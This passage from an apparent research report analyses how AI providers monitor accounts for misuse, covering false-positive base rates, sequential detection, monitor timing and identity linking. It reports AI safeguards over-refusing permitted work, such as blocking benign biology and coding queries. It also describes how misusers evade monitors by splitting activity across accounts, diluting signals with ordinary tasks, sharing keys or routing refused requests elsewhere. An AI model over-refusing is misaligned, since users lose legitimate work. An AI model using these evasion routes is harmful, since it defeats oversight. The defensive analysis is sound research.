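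OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer to leave the full text with the business customer. OpenAI says that under Private Safety Processing, its staff see only an alert's category and severity, even after content is flagged. In Anthropic's version, the customer must provide staff to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

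This gives up less detection than deleting the text. It works well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but badly when the customer is the one misusing the model. For example, an alert to the studio that ran thousands of invented personas on dating apps would only have warned it that someone had noticed its fraud. An attack spread over several customers would also leave its pieces in separate stores, and a provider that saw only categories and severities would have little information to connect them.

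Human review before a ban or referral can catch a classifier's obvious mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that a person adds value by clearing false positives. But the reviewer has to read the private conversation, which gives up some of the privacy that the other compromises protect. Reviewers can also read the right conversation and still reach a decision that looks wrong afterwards, as happened with Tumbler Ridge.

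Appeals reduce detection the least, because the provider can restrict an account first and hear the user later. However, the provider has to explain its decision, and an attacker can learn from a detailed explanation what to avoid next time. Appeals also require evidence. Under Private Safety Processing, a customer contesting a decision can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations, but OpenAI cannot check its own alerts without the customer's help. An appeal is of little use after a police referral, because OpenAI cannot take back a report.

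## How many innocent people a wider view would flag

A monitor that reads more of an account's activity can wrongly flag more customers. Judging messages one at a time has the same problem, because the errors add up across messages.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 33% of the innocent accounts that send 400 messages, by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To flag only 1% of those accounts, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 40,000 harmless messages.

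Such a strict threshold lets more misuse through. Suppose harmless messages have normally distributed scores, and harmful ones have the same spread but score three standard deviations higher on average. The AUC is 0.98, which is very good. The classifier catches 46% of harmful messages if it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones, but only 15% if it wrongly flags one in 40,000. At the stricter threshold, it still flags 79% of people who send ten harmful messages if its misses are independent, but someone who needs only one harmful answer will usually get it.

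A monitor that reads all 400 messages and gives a single verdict can wrongly flag an innocent account only once. With a false-positive rate of 1% per account, it would flag far fewer innocent customers than the classifier that errs once in 1,000 messages. But if the provider runs the monitor again after every session, each run could produce another false flag. A fair comparison should count the innocent accounts that each method flags over the same period.

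### The base-rate problem

Axelsson made the original argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the article's example, a network with a few dozen users records 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. If the software catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. At one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

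The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

correct flags / false flags = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The first factor depends on who uses the service, and the second on the monitor. When misuse is rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than improving recall. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.001% multiplies it by 1,000.

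*Magnet* compares a monitor that judges sessions separately with one, also called Magnet, that tracks what a user has obtained. If half the test scenarios were harmless, the separate-session monitor raised three false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios and Magnet raised six. The ratio r / f is then 25 for the separate-session monitor and 21 for Magnet. Magnet catches more misusers, but each of its flags is slightly weaker evidence of misuse.

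As an illustration, the table applies these rates to an invented service with a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. Isak and Dressman make no such estimate.

| Monitor | Misusers caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged per misuser caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 45 | 17,900 | 400 |
| Magnet | 75 | 35,700 | 480 |

Magnet catches 30 more misusers and flags about 17,900 more innocent accounts, nearly 600 for each additional misuser. For at least half its flags to be correct at this base rate, Magnet would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 13,000 innocent accounts.

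Six errors are too few to establish Magnet's real rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 7.6%, which would mean flagging between 13,000 and 76,000 innocent accounts. For separate sessions, it runs from 0.4% to 5.1%. The intervals overlap so much that the test can't show which monitor flags more innocent people.

Even a perfect result on a small sample can't rule out a false alarm rate high enough to flag many innocent people. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested a system that screens genetic designs made with AI agents. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research cases, yet the 95% upper bound on its refusal rate for such cases was about 1%, or 10,000 in a million. A provider would need to test a monitor on about 40,000 innocent accounts without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 13,000.

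Magnet's harmless test scenarios included failed attacks. If those caused most of the six false alarms, the false-alarm rate for ordinary customers could be much lower. But Magnet's errors can accumulate over a longer history than the test contained.

The base rate also varies with the kind of misuse. If one account in 100 were committing fraud, about 17% of the accounts flagged at Magnet's rates would be guilty, which might be good enough for choosing accounts to investigate. Attempts to build weapons are presumably much rarer than one in 10,000, so an even smaller share of flagged accounts would be guilty.

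### Why honest specialists keep getting flagged

These calculations treat all innocent accounts as equally likely to be flagged. In practice, false alarms are more common for people whose work resembles misuse. A security researcher asks about vulnerabilities every day, and a biologist may study one pathogen for years. A crime novelist asks about poisons repeatedly, and a content moderator pastes in threats to have them classified.

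Alfano and colleagues found that Iris flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests at the threshold that flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. Three general-purpose language models flagged between 2.3% and 3.3% of the same requests. If Iris's errors were independent, a researcher who sent 20 such requests would have a 69% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

Averages over all users can hide this burden. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The drop suggests the safeguards blocked more than a third of the questions.

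Many of those blocks were deliberate. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model and expected many false positives. This was a defensible way to release the model sooner, but it makes the blocks poor evidence about the people who triggered them. An account monitor that treated each block as a warning sign would count Anthropic's caution as evidence against the biologist.

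Errors also tend to repeat for the same people. The system in *BioFirewall* wrongly flagged 6.8% of 605 harmless genes, or about 41. If it treats a gene the same way each time, a researcher working on one of those 41 will trigger it repeatedly, while most colleagues never will. The same can happen with personal subjects. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three language models flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Someone who often writes about that experience could accumulate flags without writing anything harmful.

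Iris's false flags also clustered. Its published rates imply about 370 of them on chunks of wholly harmless sessions, but they fell in only 188 of the 3,454 such sessions, about two per affected session. This clustering makes the case against each affected person look stronger.

This can mislead badly. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and toxicologists make up 1% of innocent users. Half of every misuser's messages are about toxins, as are half of toxicologists' messages, and nobody else asks about toxins.

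A random message from a misuser is 100 times as likely to be about toxins as one from an innocent user. One such message raises the odds of misuse from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 100. A monitor that treats messages as independent multiplies the odds by 100 for each new message about toxins, so after three it puts them at 100 to 1 in favour of misuse.

But the first question already showed that the user was either a misuser or a toxicologist, and both ask later questions about toxins equally often, so the correct odds of misuse stay at about 1 to 100 after three questions or 300. A monitor that adds up suspicion scores makes the same mistake, so an honest toxicologist seems more suspicious with every week of work.

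Averaging the scores keeps the total from growing, but it doesn't turn a long history into independent evidence. If any two scores from the same user have correlation ρ, the average of n scores is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With ρ = 0.2, 100 messages are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth just under five.

Some suspicion scores are designed to rise with use. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a defence against people who copy a model by querying it. One part of its score depends only on the number of queries in the session and reaches its maximum of 0.35 after 250 queries. In simulations, no honest user triggered a false alarm. The one who came closest was preparing for an exam with rapid questions about definitions, and the 95th percentile of that user's scores was 0.57, just below the alarm threshold of 0.6. A slightly more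 persistent student might trigger a false alarm.

### What appeals can measure

Successful appeals offer evidence from real accounts. Anthropic published the figures below in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the latter page's January and July 2026 updates. The appeal and reversal counts for the second half of 2025 come from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which reproduces Anthropic's data.

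| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

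Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The totals are consistent with either explanation. They also include bans for reasons other than misuse, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and don't show how many of the successful appeals came from security researchers or biologists.

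The number of wrongful bans is harder to estimate than the number of reversals. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The 1.2 million figure is probably much too high, since the owner of a genuine account has more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake ones. But 42,000 is probably too low, because some innocent people give up and reviewers may reject valid appeals.

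Calculating a false-positive rate from either figure would require the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic monitored. Both figures exclude people whose messages a classifier blocked without any effect on their accounts.

Anthropic's reversal rate is lower than that of large online platforms. The European Commission reports that platforms in the European Union have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. That figure covers posts as well as accounts, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. A company can also have a low reversal rate because its reviewers are reluctant to overrule its systems.

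An outside reviewer could help to distinguish accuracy from reluctance, but would need to see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms outside court. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) found that in the vast majority of the centre's cases about account suspensions, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed for an independent review. Reviewing a ban based on months of AI conversations would be even harder, because the provider would have to disclose much more.

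### What it costs to protect innocent users

A provider could set a different threshold for each account by comparing a new score with the user's past ones. If μ<sub>u</sub> is the average of user u's earlier scores and σ<sub>u</sub> is their standard deviation, the monitor raises a flag when

(s − μ<sub>u</sub>) / σ<sub>u</sub> ≥ θ

If the monitor compared each account with its own history, a toxicologist whose scores are always high would stop triggering alarms. But Axelsson noted that an attacker could teach this kind of system to treat illegitimate activity as normal, for example by escalating slowly. A new account has no history, so the provider would need a different rule for it.

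Permanent exemptions carry a related risk, because if a provider exempts a toxicologist's account and somebody later steals it, the exemption also covers the thief. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that measures to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist in collections of rules for detecting cyberattacks.

Instead of relying on one person's past, the provider could compare specialists with each other and check whether a virologist's requests are unusual for a virologist. It would first have to know what virologists normally request. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) identifies a lack of good baselines as a current obstacle to detecting unusual use of sensitive genetic data. The provider might also have to infer people's occupations from private conversations, which would further intrude on their privacy.

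Misusers can be specialists too. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. Anthropic described the people in its five detailed case studies as working scientists and could not be certain whether the researchers intended harm. Such people might look ordinary when compared with their colleagues. When intent is uncertain, a provider may also never learn which of its flags were wrong, which limits any measurement of false positives.

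Verifying a user's profession gives a provider information that the conversations don't contain. If a user asks 100 questions about malware, the provider learns little about their intentions from the last one, but confirming that they work for a security company can change how it interprets all 100. OpenAI introduced this kind of verification in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for its standard tier covers only the authorised person or service, organisation, project, model and product.

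Approval is not automatic, and OpenAI limits its biology programme to eligible researchers at approved organisations. This excludes many of the people a monitor is likely to wrongly flag, including novelists, students and independent researchers. Verification also requires users to give up some anonymity, and a verified employee can still misuse the model.

A second review can remove many false flags, but the base rate determines how many there are to remove. In the Magnet illustration, reviewers would receive about 35,800 accounts. At ten minutes each, reading them would take nearly 6,000 hours. If the reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent users and mistakenly cleared 10% of the misusers, about 68 misusers and 357 innocent people would remain, so about five in six of the remaining suspects would be innocent.

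Even that assumes the reviewers stay attentive when only about one in 480 accounts they review belongs to a misuser. Axelsson cited research on industrial plants and ships suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Using a language model instead would avoid lapses from boredom, but the model may repeat the first monitor's mistakes if it is given the same text. The review would also expose the conversations of tens of thousands of innocent people to another reader.

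The provider can instead reduce what a false flag costs. If P is the probability that a flagged user is a misuser, B is the benefit of acting against a misuser and C is the harm of acting against an innocent person, acting does more good than harm when

P × B > (1 − P) × C

For Magnet's flags in the illustration, B would have to be about 480 times C. A brief switch to a weaker model might meet that condition if it could prevent a biological attack, but banning someone for suspected fraud probably wouldn't.

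Anthropic uses such a switch for most requests that its Fable classifiers block, though it says some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no substitute answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of how the switch affects users' results. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not account for the whole gap.

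A mild response can also make a provider more willing to flag harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says its cyber classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added before restoring access in July flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Each interruption may be small, but a programmer could run into many.

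Temporary restrictions are harsher, but they limit how long a mistake lasts. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may withdraw access to its cyber models. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal. OpenAI restricts an individual end user only after human review and warnings, but a business that hasn't given its users separate identifiers may lose access altogether.

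Users can challenge a mild response only if they know about it. Some of Fable 5's restrictions on AI research were invisible at first. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

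## How soon a wider view can act

A monitor that recognises misuse only from several messages together can't act until those messages have arrived. Reaching a judgement may then take milliseconds for a small probe, or days if the provider reviews accounts once a week. Faster hardware shortens the computation but not the wait for evidence, which depends on how much each message reveals.

### Adding up weak evidence

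In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald described a rule for how long to wait before deciding. The investigator first sets the acceptable risk of each kind of mistake, then collects cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose.

Applied to an account, the rule starts from each message's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that message is from a misuser than from an innocent user. The monitor adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

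S<sub>n</sub> = Σ log [P(x<sub>i</sub> | misuser) / P(x<sub>i</sub> | innocent)]

It flags the account if S<sub>n</sub> reaches an upper threshold, clears it if S<sub>n</sub> falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next message. If the provider will accept flagging a share α of innocent accounts and clearing a share β of misusers, the upper threshold is approximately log((1 − β)/α) and the lower one is approximately log(β/(1 − α)).

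Suppose a weak signal appears in 30% of misusers' messages and 10% of harmless ones. A message with the signal triples the odds of misuse, which adds log 3, or 1.099, to the total. A message without it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, which subtracts 0.251. On average, each message from a misuser adds

0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 ≈ 0.154

If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, the total has to reach log 10,000, or 9.21, before misuse is as likely as innocence. That takes about 60 messages (9.21 / 0.154), though by chance about 15% of misusers would send more than 90 messages before the monitor reached even odds.

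The wait grows quickly if the misuser also uses the account for ordinary tasks. If half the messages are ordinary, the signal appears in only 20% of them, and the average gain falls to 0.0187. Reaching even odds then takes about 490 messages, eight times as many as when every message is misuse, because each message without the signal counts as evidence of innocence. A monitor designed for a half-and-half mixture would need only about 210 messages, but the provider would have to guess the mixture correctly.

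An account that sends ten messages a day reaches 60 messages in six days and 490 in seven weeks. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted the earliest messages by then, but the test could continue because it needs only one running total per account.

### What shortens the wait

The table changes one part of the example at a time. The last column gives an upper limit on the share of innocent accounts that the monitor would ever flag. If the monitor flags an account once the evidence has multiplied the odds by B, that share is at most 1/B, however many messages the accounts send.

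| Change to the example | Average messages before a flag | Innocent accounts flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Signal appears in 1% of harmless messages, not 10% | 12 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Monitor flags at odds of 1 to 100, not even odds | 30 | 1 in 100 |
| One account in 100 belongs to a misuser | 30 | about 1 in 100 |

Lowering the threshold halves the wait, but on a service with a million accounts and 100 misusers, it raises the maximum number of innocent people flagged from about 100 to about 10,000. A higher base rate also halves the wait. Up to 1% of innocent users could again be flagged, but the service would have about 10,000 misusers, so roughly half the flags would be correct.

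A stronger signal cuts the wait to 12 messages without raising the limit on false alarms, but that limit holds only if the signal is equally rare among all innocent users. A toxicologist whose messages carry the signal as often as a misuser's would be flagged after about 12 messages instead of 60. The limit in the table doesn't apply to this person, because the test treats each message as new evidence.

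A long innocent history also delays the flag. Each harmless message lowers the total by 0.116 on average, so 100 of them would lower it by 11.6. If someone then stole the account, the monitor would reach its threshold only after about 136 of their messages. A variant called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero. But any innocent account that stays active long enough will cause a false alarm. At a threshold of 9.21, an innocent account sends an average of at least 10,000 messages before that happens.

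*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a cumulative sum of evidence across turns to detect attackers who gradually persuade a model to give a harmful answer. The monitor warned of the attack an average of 1.11 turns before that answer and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the cumulative sum, it warned 1.49 turns ahead but flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. Letting evidence build up therefore delayed the warning by about 0.4 turns and avoided more than two-fifths of the false alarms.

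That result comes from conversations averaging about five turns, and the method may do worse on long ones. Yan and colleagues subtract the average score of a harmless conversation at each turn. The running total for a harmless conversation then doesn't tend to fall back towards zero, and over hundreds of turns random fluctuations could push it past the threshold. Subtracting a little more would prevent this but slow detection.

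Statistical theory sets a minimum average delay for any detector with a given false-alarm rate, and that minimum is shorter when each observation provides more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculates a minimum of about 1.3 tokens for detecting that a model has begun to make something up, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The delay can be that short because the first invented token is much easier to detect than the ones after it, whereas decomposed misuse may have no step that stands out in this way.

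### When the average delay misleads

The simplest measure of speed is the average number of steps before a monitor flags an attack. This average can make a better monitor look worse if it leaves out missed attacks.

In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks of 20 steps each, monitor A catches 40 after three steps and misses the rest. Monitor B catches the same 40 just as quickly, and another 40 after 12 steps. The average delay among caught attacks is three steps for A and 7.5 for B, although B is no slower than A on any attack.

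The time-to-detection measure used for the cross-account monitor corrects this by giving a missed attack a delay equal to its full length. A then averages 13.2 steps and B averages 10. But under this measure, missing a short attack can score better than catching a long one late. Missing a five-step attack adds five steps to the total, while catching a 40-step attack at step ten adds ten. Researchers should therefore report recall alongside time to detection.

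Yan and colleagues measure how many turns the alarm comes before the harmful answer. Their formula gives no value for attacks that never raise an alarm, and their monitor missed 11% of attacks. The result also depends heavily on the criterion for calling an answer harmful. They required two of three classifiers to agree, and the alarm came an average of 1.11 turns before the harmful answer. If one classifier is enough, the alarm comes an average of 1.53 turns after it.

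Tests can also give a monitor information that wouldn't be available in time to act. In *PsychoPass*, simple classifiers got near-perfect results largely by counting the turns in each conversation, but that total isn't available to a monitor judging the second turn. Short openings still predicted attacks better than chance, so some early warning seems possible.

Researchers who screen social media posts for signs of depression have faced the same problem for longer. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) describes a common measure, the early risk detection error. A miss costs 1, and a correct alarm after k posts costs

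1 − 1 / (1 + e<sup>k − o</sup>)

where o is a deadline. With a deadline of 50 posts, an alarm at post 45 costs less than 0.01 and one at post 55 costs more than 0.99, nearly as much as a miss.

The measure depends on how heavily it penalises false alarms. In the original contest, 52 of the 401 people were depressed, and the organisers set the penalty for a false alarm at 52/401, about 0.13. Flagging everybody immediately would have incurred a total penalty of about 45, compared with 52 for flagging nobody. If a provider set its penalties in the same way, a monitor that immediately flagged every customer would also score better than one that flagged none.

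A single deadline also works poorly for detecting misuse, because one attack may need three answers and another 60. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests giving each user a separate deadline. It adds that a false alarm based on very little evidence may be more serious than a later one about somebody whose behaviour is already ambiguous.

*Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* proposes another measure, which combines the F1 score with the median delay of correct alarms. Misses lower the F1 score, so a monitor can't improve its result by ignoring difficult cases. But the median gives little information about how late the slowest correct alarms came.

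A provider may care less about the average delay than about how many attacks it stops in time. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets its threshold to stop a chosen share of attacks in time. The method starts with known attacks, each labelled with the last turn at which stopping it would still prevent the harm. It then picks the least strict threshold that stops the chosen share by their labelled turns, counting any attack it never stops as a failure. If new attacks come from the same mixture as the known ones, the method guarantees that it will, on average, stop the chosen share of them in time.

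The guarantee requires surprisingly few known attacks, but their number limits how strong it can be. With 15 known attacks, the method can't guarantee stopping more than 15 in 16 attacks, about 94%, unless it ends every conversation immediately. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmless conversations are stopped. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the monitor to stop 5% of harmless conversations, between 3% and 47% of attacks still got through, depending on the collection. In a test with unfamiliar attack strategies, the guarantee held in most but not all cases.

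### Flags that come too early

A wider view can also cause a monitor to act too soon. Pramod and colleagues recorded where the first flag fell in each harmful session. They defined a harm window that begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A flag before the window is early, one inside it is timely, and one after it is late.

The table gives their results on decomposed misuse for four monitors, all running on the model Gemma 4. For each column they used the best threshold that flagged no more than 10% of harmless sessions, so the two figures in a row may come from different thresholds.

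| What the monitor reads | What it judges, and when | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag timely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message | The agent's action, at each agent message | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's action, at each agent message | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation so far | The quotes, at each agent message | 93% | 50% |
| Whole conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks, at every message | 96% | 17% |

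The first two monitors assess the same thing equally often, so comparing them shows the effect of reading more. The monitor with the wider view caught 16 more sessions in every hundred and flagged 10 more at the right time. This is good evidence that earlier messages help, at least in this test.

The effect of judging more often is harder to isolate, because the monitor that judged every message also looked for intent instead of harmful actions. Most of its early flags came on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. After Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, it performed about as well as the monitor that read the same text but judged only the agent's messages. Its poor timing therefore came largely from being able to flag one message sooner.

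For most of the monitors, nearly all the mistimed flags came early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A provider might welcome an early flag on a real attack, but acting on it would mean interrupting the user before the provider could point to anything harmful, which is harder to defend.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Language models labelled the start of the window, and two of them chose the same message in only 27 of 40 sessions. Counting flags up to four messages early as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points. The researchers also used the test sessions to choose the thresholds for the timely column. Setting them on separate sessions lowered Gemma's results by about 12 points on average.

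Flags were much better timed when an outsider had planted instructions in the agent's material. The harm windows in these sessions typically covered only two messages, yet the monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's action gave a timely first flag in 95% of sessions. The agent's harmful action was explicit in these cases, so the monitor had less preparation to mistake for the harm itself.

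### The time needed to compute a judgement

Once the evidence has arrived, a small monitor can judge it almost immediately. Alfano and colleagues tested their Iris probe with 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a GPU with the model. The probe raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds and cut output by 4.8%. This short delay is worth accepting because the probe can stop an answer partway through. Iris also scores the user's request, so it caught most of the recorded successful attacks before the answer began.

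A monitor can instead judge the request before the model answers, which avoids generating an answer that the provider then blocks. Zhang and colleagues found that this could weaken detection. When people wrote the attacks and the model was told to comply, 58% got through a monitor that judged only requests and earlier turns, and 47% got through one that also read the new answer. For automated attacks against one model, the rates were almost the same, at 11.5% and 12.5% respectively. The two settings count success differently, since answering a malicious request counts as a failure even if the answer is harmless, so these comparisons are only approximate.

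Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes far more work than reading each message once. In a session of 100 equally long messages, a language model that does this reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages. Checking after every tenth message reduces that to 550 but delays the judgement by 4.5 messages on average. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the work of rereading, though a provider may still prefer to check less often.

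A monitor that waits until the session ends reads the conversation only once and can take all of it into account. By then, however, the user has every answer, and the provider can only restrict later use.

Reviewing many accounts together can take longer still, because a million stored transcripts form about 500 billion pairs to compare. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* uses running clusters to avoid most of these comparisons.

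| When the monitor judges | Delay once the evidence exists | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| While the model writes | About 0.1 seconds before the first token, for Iris on a shared GPU | The rest of the answer |
| Before each answer, using requests from all accounts | Under 0.3 seconds for 99% of requests, for TwinGate | The answer |
| At the end of a session | The rest of the session, plus one reading of it | Later sessions |
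| In a nightly or weekly review | Up to a day or a week, plus the time to run the review | Later activity |

The interval between reviews matters most when an operation moves quickly. At two requests per second, a rate the 2025 espionage campaign often exceeded at its peak, attackers would send 172,800 requests between nightly reviews. With weekly reviews, an operation that began at a random time would run for three and a half days on average before anyone checked.

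Human review can take longer than all the computing. Ten reviewers working 40 hours a week would need about 15 weeks to read the accounts flagged in the earlier Magnet illustration. The provider would therefore have to restrict some accounts before anyone had read them or let some misusers continue for months.

### Which harms can wait

A late verdict is useful when the harm depends on continued access. The fraudulent job applicants needed help with each new employer and then with the daily work, so closing their accounts after 60 messages, or even 490, could still have prevented much of the fraud. The same is true of spam networks, fake dating profiles and attempts to copy a model through millions of exchanges. A late verdict does little good when the first useful answer gives the user what they still need to cause harm, such as the missing step in making a nerve agent or a working exploit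 for a system that nobody has fixed. The provider can't take back that answer, just as it can't recover stolen data that an agent has sent out. For these harms, it needs a verdict before the answer reaches the user, and an account's history helps only if it has raised enough suspicion by then. Long computer intrusions fall in between, because a flag after the attackers have mapped a network but before they have copied its files can still prevent most of the damage.

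## Whether requests can be tied to the same person

A monitor that judges an account's history works best if one person wrote everything in it and used no other account. The buffer that Brown and colleagues tested depends on this because it tracks each user by a stable account or identifier. But people can share an account or use several.

### When several people share an account

Applications usually reach a model through an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. If 10,000 pupils use a homework helper, all their requests may therefore appear to come from one customer.

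Sharing a key can hide one person's misuse. In the earlier example of a running test, a weak signal appeared in 30% of a misuser's messages and 10% of harmless ones, and the test took about 60 messages to reach even odds. If that misuser is one of 1,000 equally active people behind a key, the signal appears in only 10.02% of the key's messages. Each message then lowers the test's running total by about 0.116 on average, so the test would almost never flag the key.

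Sharing an account can also make innocent people look guilty. Suppose a fraud requires four documents, and an honest customer has a 1 in 20 chance of needing each one, independently of the others. Only one customer in 160,000 would obtain all four. But if 50 such customers share an account, there is a 73% chance that its history contains all four, and a monitor that keeps an inventory of the documents would attribute them to one person. The same thing can happen in a household, where a nurse asks about fatal doses of a drug and the nurse's partner uses the same subscription to ask how soon a life insurance policy pays out.

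Some account sharing happens without the owner's knowledge. Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A monitor reading that key's history would have found the misuse but attributed it to the company, which was itself a victim.

### When one person uses several accounts

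If the misuser in the running test spread 60 messages evenly over ten accounts, the provider would still have all the evidence it needed, but each account's total would average only about 0.9, against a threshold of 9.21.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to what it believes was a small freelance team in Russia building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so a monitor that judged each account separately could not have found anything wrong with them. But linking accounts could also cause a freelancer who knew nothing about the drones to lose an account because of a colleague's project.

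Bans also depend on linking new accounts to the people already banned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The platform also used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse, so no single company's records could show both what the researchers asked Claude and what they obtained from the other model.

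Providers look for circumstantial links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or internet address. In the poxvirus grant application case, Anthropic found that the reseller had logged in through the same proxies (servers that hide a user's real address) as a banned network of accounts. But colleagues share an office network and families share cards, so these clues can link people who aren't working together.

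Even a very accurate matching rule can produce many false links. Suppose a rule wrongly links one in every million pairs of unrelated accounts. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so the rule would create about 500,000 false links, and the average account would be part of one. If the provider compared accounts only with a list of 10,000 banned ones, about 1% of innocent users would still match an account on the list.

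### Identifiers that developers pass on

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers create the end-user identifiers by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code. The same user always gets the same code, so OpenAI can link the requests without receiving either one.

The identifiers are optional. If a request includes one, OpenAI can delay replies to a single suspicious user while it runs extra checks. An organisation loses access to GPT-5 if its high-risk requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, after a warning email. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns its customers that all requests without an identifier share one identity, so a block that one user triggers can affect the whole account.

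An identifier is only as reliable as the developer's own log-in system. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, which can link requests within one visit but not across separate visits by the same person. A blocked user can also return with a new email address. OpenAI tells developers to prevent this and suggests requiring users to register, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account. It says asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

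Even honest developers can split a user's history by mistake. They have to send the same identifier separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces, and they may forget one. If one application hashes email addresses and another hashes internal account numbers, a person who uses both will look like two people. A dishonest developer is a bigger problem, because it could invent a new identifier for every request and make one attacker look like 1,000 customers.

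### Checking identity documents

Identity verification links requests to a person more strongly than an email address does, because a passport is harder to replace. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when someone wants certain capabilities or during routine checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks for certain products, models and programmes. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also occasionally asks users for a government ID and makes no exceptions.

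Both companies require the original physical document and reject scans and digital driving licences. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. Someone who wanted ten verified accounts would therefore need ten people's documents.

That rule covers only what OpenAI puts behind verification. People who fail the check for an API feature can keep the access they already had, so the rule does little to stop someone from running several ordinary accounts. Business verification establishes a company's legal name, address and registration number, but the provider doesn't know which employee typed a request.

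### Vetted access for biology and cybersecurity

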